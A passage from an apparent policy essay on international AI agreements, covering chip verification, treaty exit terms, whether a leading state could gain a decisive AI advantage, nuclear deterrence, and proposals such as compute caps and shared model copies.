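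Governments could start with simpler checks, such as using a chip's response time to estimate its distance from a server, or sending inspectors to data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing such methods on American export controls before relying on them in a treaty. These methods detect violations but do not stop them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only whether verification and enforcement methods are technically feasible, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that a leading state would probably raise.

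### How an agreement would end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes more pessimistically that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply would be reputation. He imagines an agreement between NATO's members and China that caps the computing power used to train a model, and assumes the United States stays about seven months ahead.

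Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set conditions for declaring the problem solved and ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly covered members who wanted to leave early. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

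Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

These terms offer less protection against a leader inside the agreement. Four months' notice is shorter than the seven-month lead he assumes, and it helps only if the leader gives it. The five-year limit may matter more. Better methods and data would keep improving AI under the cap, so the American lead could grow during those years. The United States could then leave lawfully by declining to extend the agreement, just when it had the most to gain from leaving. A fixed term is useful when nobody knows what the right rules are, but it also gives a rising leader a chance to renegotiate when the term ends.

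### Whether a decisive gap is possible

These difficulties would matter less if a decisive gap never opened. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AI could reach a point where the leader can hold its advantage indefinitely, through new weapons or cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of a few months could be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

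Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues instead that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily against a great power, because modern armies have learned to spread out, hide and adapt under the constant threat of a decisive blow. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that systems that excel in controlled tests often fail against a determined opponent. These are good reasons to doubt a quick victory on the battlefield.

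A country might gain a decisive advantage without winning a war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes a scenario in which the leader's economy grows faster as it gets larger, until the country produces more than 99 per cent of world output. The leader need not attack anyone or break any international norm along the way, though Forethought thinks it would succeed only if it tried hard. Such a leader could keep a promise never to trample other states while giving them very little protection.

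Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated competition between two economies under thousands of different assumptions. In some runs, technology spread and the follower caught up. In others, the leader earned more from using AI, spent the money on more hardware and pulled further ahead, even though its AI was not improving itself. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people can keep it under control, so the results do not show how likely either outcome is. They do suggest that a lasting gap does not require a sudden leap in intelligence.

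The gap might also be brief. The Austrian research institute oiip notes that open models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months, which the record since 2023 supports, but it adds that this may not continue. A short lead could also become a long one if the leader used it to sabotage its rivals' AI development, which IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes as possible once the lead is large enough. A ban on such sabotage might therefore protect other states more than a general promise of restraint, provided they could tell who had caused a failure in their data centres.

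### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

A leader cannot simply impose its will on a country that can destroy its cities. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could remove that deterrent by the mid-2030s. AI might cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth, so the leader could afford satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. If a missile cost $1 million and the interceptor to stop it cost $100,000, a rival could not restore its deterrent by building more missiles.

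Pimpale's figures make a tenfold fall in costs look difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, it would also have to cut production costs by around two thirds to four fifths. He expects some production savings, because many components are expensive mainly for the engineering and testing that go into them, and he thinks military products have more waste to remove. But he has not shown that the savings would be that large.

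A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a nuclear arsenal might still leave too many warheads, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview. If the target had 600, 30 would survive, and few leaders would accept that risk. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, also reports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's point that nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, so a government could hardly ever be confident that it would work.

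The threat of nuclear retaliation therefore seems likely to protect Russia and China from conquest for some time. It protects them less against smaller abuses, because threatening nuclear war over a broken inspection rule would not be credible. Japan, South Korea and Canada have no nuclear weapons and rely on American ones, which cannot protect them from the United States.

### Whether force would be worth using

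A dominant state might still prefer willing partners. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to conquer anyone, partly for ethical and political reasons. This precedent is weaker than it sounds because the early American arsenal was tiny and could not dislodge the Red Army from Eastern Europe. The monopoly therefore never amounted to a decisive capability gap.

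Coercion is also expensive mainly because people resist it, so soldiers have to occupy territory and officials have to find out who is disobeying. If AI systems did this work cheaply, the leader would save less by winning consent. Its citizens might still object to ruling others by force, and that could restrain an American government more than any foreign penalty. But this restraint would depend on American politics, and the type-shift problem applies to it fully.

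### Whether rules could change the leader first

Jervis replied to Schweller that institutions work mainly by shaping what leaders want and which tools they have. If his argument holds for AI, rules signed now could affect which weapons the armed forces build and which plans officers rehearse. By the time a decisive gap opened, the leading state might lack both the desire and the means to exploit it.

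The argument works best for abilities that a state must develop deliberately, such as chemical warfare. But a model that becomes better at programming also tends to become better at breaking into computers, whether or not anyone intended it. The armed forces would still need units, procedures and permission to use the ability, so early rules could slow them down. But AI is improving quickly, so there may be little time for habits to form.

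### Promises about later and rules about now

Many of these proposals leave the leader with all its capability and try to influence how it behaves later. Others change who holds the capability.

| Rule | Who holds the capability | What would sustain the rule after a gap opened |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to trample others | The leader | Reputation and domestic politics |
| Sovereignty clause in model specifications | The leader | Very little, since the leader could retrain its models |
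| Chips in escrow abroad | The leader, with part of it in a host's reach | Fear of losing the chips |
| Cap on training | Nobody above the cap | Inspection, and the leader's own fear of accidents |
| Several states able to disable one another's chips | Each state, unless another objects | The leader's need for those chips |
| Copies of models on partners' chips | The leader and its partners | The partners' possession of the copies |

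Caps are the most common proposal. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposed thresholds for stricter oversight ranged ten-thousand-fold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. Most would need regular revision as companies learned to do more with less computing power. Caps might also fail to limit the capability gap, because a country with better methods could stay ahead under the same cap. Aarne and Petrie therefore also consider limits on each country's total computing power.

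A leader might accept a cap if it feared losing control of its own systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. A leader that is well ahead and sufficiently afraid of catastrophe may prefer to pause, but the follower may then race to overtake it. A cap would therefore need strict checks on the weaker side too. Unlike the fear of retaliation, the fear of an accident does not fade as rivals get weaker, so it could sustain a cap even after a decisive gap had opened. But that fear would not stop the leader from using its existing systems against others.

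Shared copies of a model are harder to revoke. Aarne and Petrie describe a way for a leader to place a model on another state's secured chips. That state could use the model privately but not extract its files, and the leader could not take it back. The partner would have no claim on the next version, as with a downloaded open-weight model. It would also need enough of its own chips to make the copy useful.

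The leader has least reason to accept the rules that would restrain it most. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a promise to respect others' sovereignty, because such a promise lets them keep their advantage. They think states behind in AI may do better to demand a guaranteed balance of power while they still have military and economic leverage. Sytsma's simulations support acting early, since a follower's actions had much more effect while the economic gap was small. But Pimpale points out that a leader has no incentive to join a treaty that would benefit only the weaker side, and Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis.

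Middle powers may therefore have to start with a request that the leader would lose little by granting. The United States might give them a permanent copy of a current model while Chinese companies are only months behind, because it would be giving up an advantage it expected to lose soon anyway. It would be much more reluctant if it expected the model to stay out of its rivals' reach for years.
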